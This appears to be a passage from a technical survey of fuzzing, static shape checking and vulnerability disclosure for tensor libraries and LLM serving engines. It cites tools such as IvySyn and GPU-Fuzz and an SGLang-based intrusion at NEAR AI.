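Random bytes make poor test inputs for a tensor operation. If an operation takes three arguments and each could have any of ten types, a random choice gets all three types right about once in 1,000 attempts. The operation rejects the rest before its kernel runs, so a fuzzer needs information about which types the operation accepts.

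Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, took this information from the kernels' C++ code, which declares the type of every argument. Their tool tests TensorFlow and PyTorch in four steps:

1. It puts a wrapper around each kernel and runs the developers' existing tests, which supply realistic arguments.
2. When a test reaches a kernel, the wrapper calls the kernel repeatedly with altered arguments, such as dimensions of zero, shapes with up to 15 dimensions, and very large or negative values.
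3. It records the number of each attempt. If the process crashes, the last number identifies the input responsible.
4. It translates that input into a short Python program, so that developers can reproduce the crash.

The researchers chose these alterations after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs and some PyTorch bug reports. Random dimension sizes caused the most crashes, 46 of the 135 that the tool could reproduce from Python. Tensors with extreme values caused another 25.

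IvySyn tested 1,159 kernels and found crashes in 184. The developers fixed 61 of the problems as security vulnerabilities, and 39 received CVEs. Those CVEs probably include most of the 2022 TensorFlow advisories that credit Brown University, where four of the five IvySyn researchers worked.

Most of the crashes could only stop the program. The researchers examined 55 crashes caused by illegal memory accesses, of which 28 involved null pointers. The other 27 were more serious because an attacker might use them to read or change memory. Of TensorFlow's 86 reproducible crashes, 56 were deliberate halts, while none of PyTorch's 49 were.

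The next table compares IvySyn with Atheris, a Google fuzzer that records which parts of the code each input reaches and favours inputs that reach new parts. Both tested the same 308 TensorFlow and 283 PyTorch kernels.

| Fuzzer | TensorFlow crashes | PyTorch crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Atheris without type information | 47 | 9 |
| Atheris with type information from IvySyn | 64 | 18 |
| IvySyn | 80 | 25 |

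IvySyn ignores code coverage but found more crashes than coverage-guided fuzzing, so knowing the argument types and trying extreme values mattered more here than exploring new code. However, IvySyn alters inputs in ways drawn from past flaws, so it is best at finding similar ones. DocTer, an older tool that relies on people to describe valid arguments, found fewer crashes overall but 11 that IvySyn missed. One reason is that IvySyn does not vary settings that TensorFlow fixes before a kernel starts.

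### Finding memory errors that cause no crash

IvySyn detected an error only if the process crashed, but an out-of-bounds access on a GPU often succeeds without any error. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran every test under Compute Sanitizer, NVIDIA's memory checker.

They wrote 45 rules for 13 kinds of operation. One rule gives the output height of a convolution, which slides a small filter across an image:

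output height = (input height + 2 × padding − spacing × (filter height − 1) − 1) ÷ step + 1

Padding adds empty rows at the top and bottom, spacing is the distance between the rows the filter reads, and step is how far the filter moves each time. If the input height is 128, the filter height is 5 and the other values are 1, the output height is 126.

GPU-Fuzz uses a constraint solver to find a combination of numbers that satisfies a set of equations and inequalities. It then forbids some of those numbers, so the solver has to find a different combination. GPU-Fuzz runs each combination in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework.

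It found 13 new bugs, seven of which were invalid memory accesses. Five of those seven produced no error message, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have missed them. (According to the paper's conclusion, most of the 13 were silent, but its list doesn't support this.) One of the seven had a familiar cause, the conversion of an element count from 64 to 32 bits, after which the kernel wrote outside its block of memory. The arguments were valid according to PyTorch's documentation.

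GPU-Fuzz probably missed some errors too, because Compute Sanitizer often fails to detect accesses that land far beyond the end of a block.

The researchers also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, which generates whole neural networks. In four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz found 26 memory errors on average, while NNSmith found none. The 26 are probably failed tests rather than separate bugs, since the whole project reported only seven distinct memory errors. NNSmith found almost 300 cases per run in which results disagreed, a type of error GPU-Fuzz does not look for.

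### What 929 bugs in serving engines looked like

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) studied 929 bugs in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. Liu, Zhang and colleagues sampled bug reports that the projects had closed by December 2024 and sorted the causes by hand into 28 types.

About 65% of the bugs caused a crash, but this figure includes bugs during installation and model conversion, most of which stop the program. Of the 664 bugs that appeared while an engine was starting up or serving requests, 301 (45%) had other symptoms, such as wrong output, a failed feature, or an unresponsive server.

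The study did not separate security flaws from other bugs, but five of its types of cause are close to the errors in tensor handling described earlier:

| Cause | Cases | Share of all 1,053 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched tensor shapes | 53 | 5.0% |
| Incorrect exception handling | 37 | 3.5% |
| Memory, cache and other resource management | 37 | 3.5% |
| Numerical errors, including overflow and division by zero | 17 | 1.6% |
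| Incorrect request parsing | 10 | 0.9% |

Together they make up about 15% of the causes. This is a rough estimate, because some of these cases don't involve missing checks, and some memory errors may be among the 184 cases the researchers labelled as faulty algorithms.

Looking only for crashes would miss many of these bugs. Of the 37 resource problems, 22 caused a crash and 7 caused abnormal performance. In one parsing bug, a malformed setting in a request made llama.cpp hang without a warning.

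Tests therefore need a time limit for each response, a record of memory use, and a check of the output, as in Zhao and colleagues' GRIEF. Liu and colleagues suggest checking for garbled characters, incoherent text, abnormal length, repetition, and differences between answers that should be identical. They tried this on llama.cpp with many combinations of settings and found two new bugs, one that caused a crash and one that produced answers of the wrong length. The developers fixed both.

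The share of bugs that don't cause a crash is probably higher than the study suggests, because its data came from users' reports and users can't report bugs they don't notice. Silent errors made up only 1% of its cases.

### What static shape checking can prove

A fuzzer can only find failures on the inputs it tries. A static shape checker analyses a program without running it, and can sometimes prove that a shape mismatch is impossible. It represents each dimension by a number or a symbol and applies each operation's rule to work out the shape of the result.

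For example, multiplying a matrix of shape (n, 512) by one of shape (512, 10) gives a matrix of shape (n, 10), whatever n is, so the checker can accept this step for every batch size. If the second matrix had shape (256, 10), the checker would report an error even if no test had run that line.

Some shapes are known only when a request arrives. In the convolution above, an image of height h gives an output of height h − 2, so the operation needs an image at least 3 pixels high. The checker can derive this condition, but the server has to test each image's height at run time.

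The same applies to reshaping. A tensor of shape (n, 6) can be reshaped into rows of four elements only if 6n is a multiple of 4, so n must be even. Other operations produce shapes that depend on the data. If an operation keeps only the non-zero elements of a tensor, the checker can't determine in advance how many will remain. It has to represent that number as a new unknown, and it may be unable to tell whether later conditions that depend on the number hold.

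A proof about shapes also depends on assumptions that an attacker may be able to break. The checker normally assumes that a tensor contains as much data as its shape requires, but a malformed model file can supply less. The checker may also treat dimensions as whole numbers with no upper limit, so it would miss a product that overflows in 32 bits. And it assumes that each kernel follows the stated rule, so it would not find a kernel that calculates an index incorrectly.

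Static checking is most useful for finding the conditions the server must test. For vLLM's image embeddings, it could have shown that the last dimension had to equal the model's hidden size. Developers would still have needed to make the server check this before passing a request to the engine.

### AI-assisted discovery

Rules for operations take a long time to write. Two researchers each spent about a month on the 45 rules for GPU-Fuzz, and those rules cover only a small part of any framework. Several newer fuzzers use language models to write the rules.

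*Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) presents Centaur, which uses a language model to work out the rules for each function and a solver to generate inputs from them. About 98% of its inputs for PyTorch and 99% for TensorFlow were valid, at least 28 percentage points higher than for three earlier tools. Centaur found 26 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 18.

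*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, 2025) describes FlashFuzz, a tool that uses a language model to write harnesses, short programs that turn a fuzzer's bytes into valid function arguments. FlashFuzz produced harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch and 662 TensorFlow functions and found 42 new bugs.

FUEL, the tool in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025), also uses language models. It runs the same program on two backends and compares the results, so it can find wrong answers as well as crashes. It found 98 bugs in PyTorch and 6 in TensorFlow, including a denial-of-service flaw in TensorFlow's convolution.

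These three tools found 172 bugs in total, although some may be duplicates. Their results are easy to trust because developers can run each failing test themselves. If the language model gets a rule wrong, the fuzzer may waste time on useless inputs, but any crash it finds is still real.

A fuzzer that follows every input rule won't find missing checks on invalid arguments, which account for many of the TensorFlow flaws described earlier. It also has to try inputs that break one rule at a time.

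AI can also help people find flaws by reading code. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) credits Jeremy Brown with finding the Ollama flaw CVE-2026-5757 through "AI-assisted vulnerability research", but doesn't name the AI system or say how much of the work it did. The flaw seems well suited to this approach because a small part of the code handled the declared size and lacked the comparison, so a reader could notice the problem without running anything.

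### Slow repairs and missing replies

Finding a bug does not mean that anyone will fix it soon. The table shows how many had fixes when each paper was written:

| Tool | Problems found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| IvySyn (2022) | 135 reproducible crashes | 61 |
| FUEL (2025) | 104 | 53 |
| FlashFuzz (2025) | 42 | 8 |
| Centaur (2026) | 26 | 1 |
| GPU-Fuzz (2026) | 13 | 1 |

Some researchers may have written their papers sooner after reporting the bugs, so the table isn't evidence that repairs are getting slower. How developers respond also depends on the project. Of the 98 bugs FUEL found in PyTorch, developers had fixed 53, including one they gave top priority. They had confirmed all six it found in TensorFlow but fixed none.

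For some of the larger flaws, the time from report to repair is known:

| Flaw | Time to a fix |
|---|---|
| Wiz's attack chain in Triton | 81 days |
| Findings in the safetensors audit | About a month for nine out of ten |
| Ollama's missing size check | 15 days after CERT/CC notified the vendor |
| Six flaws in SGLang, July 2026 | No fix when CERT/CC published them |

The Ollama figure assumes that CVE-2026-5757 and CVE-2026-7482 are the same flaw. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February 2026, and the developers added the missing check on 24 February, though they may have been responding to Cyera's separate report. A one-line reply from Ollama would have kept CERT/CC from telling users in its April note that no patch existed, and might have prevented the second CVE number.

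The CERT Coordination Center said in July 2026 that its attempts to coordinate the disclosure of six flaws with SGLang's maintainers had failed. It also had no response from them about another flaw, CVE-2026-5760. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle with a safer format, but the setting that allows pickle between SGLang's processes was still on by default.

GitHub can also close a report automatically before anyone has made a decision on it, as it did with the one about the assertion failure in llama.cpp's RPC server. Automatic closing makes sense for old questions and feature requests, but projects should exempt security reports until someone has examined them.

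Some fixes only turn a feature off, as vLLM's first fix for malformed prompt embeddings did. This is reasonable in an emergency, because developers can release it quickly and most users lose nothing. But people who need the feature will turn it back on, so developers should state clearly in the advisory that the error remains.

### The intrusion at NEAR AI

According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder used a flaw in the SGLang serving engine to run code on one of the company's inference servers. The intruder could have watched users' requests on 8 November 2026 as the server processed them.

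The intruder then moved further into the company's systems. The stolen data included names and email addresses from about 100 accounts, as well as chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. Logs exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had accessed stored conversations or uploaded files from its chat product.

The server ran SGLang inside a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to keep data private even from the company that operates the machine. The environment gave no protection because the intruder's code ran inside it, where SGLang handles requests in readable form. The 18 agents ran on an older system outside the environment.

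NEAR AI revoked sessions and credentials, took the chat product offline, and installed a fix on all its inference servers. It published its report on 9 November, the day after the intruder could have seen requests.

NEAR AI has not said which flaw the intruder used, so it is unknown whether the attack involved a malformed tensor. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), as of 10 November the company had not given a CVE number or the affected versions, or said whether the SGLang project had released a fix.

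SGLang's known flaws suggest other possibilities. Two of the three code-execution flaws in the CERT Coordination Center's July list involve unsafe loading of pickle data. One of these is in a function that receives adapter weights as tensors, but the data format causes it, not a false shape. NEAR AI says it reported its flaw to the SGLang project, so the flaw may have been new and not on any public list.

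SGLang's instructions also made some attacks easier. Antiproof's *three rces in sglang* describes a flaw in an internal port that lets anyone who can reach it run code. The port accepts only local connections by default, but every serving example in the official installation guide opens it to all network interfaces. LMCache's example configuration had the same problem. NEAR AI has not published anything that links this port to its intrusion.

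Denial of service is harder to confirm than data theft. Engines often crash because of ordinary bugs, so an operator has little reason to suspect an attacker, and the logs may not show which request was responsible. Companies are often legally required to tell people when their data is stolen, but less often to explain an outage. Public incident reports are therefore a poor guide to how often attackers use malformed or resource-intensive requests. Experiments on researchers' own servers show that such attacks can work, but not how often people attempt them.
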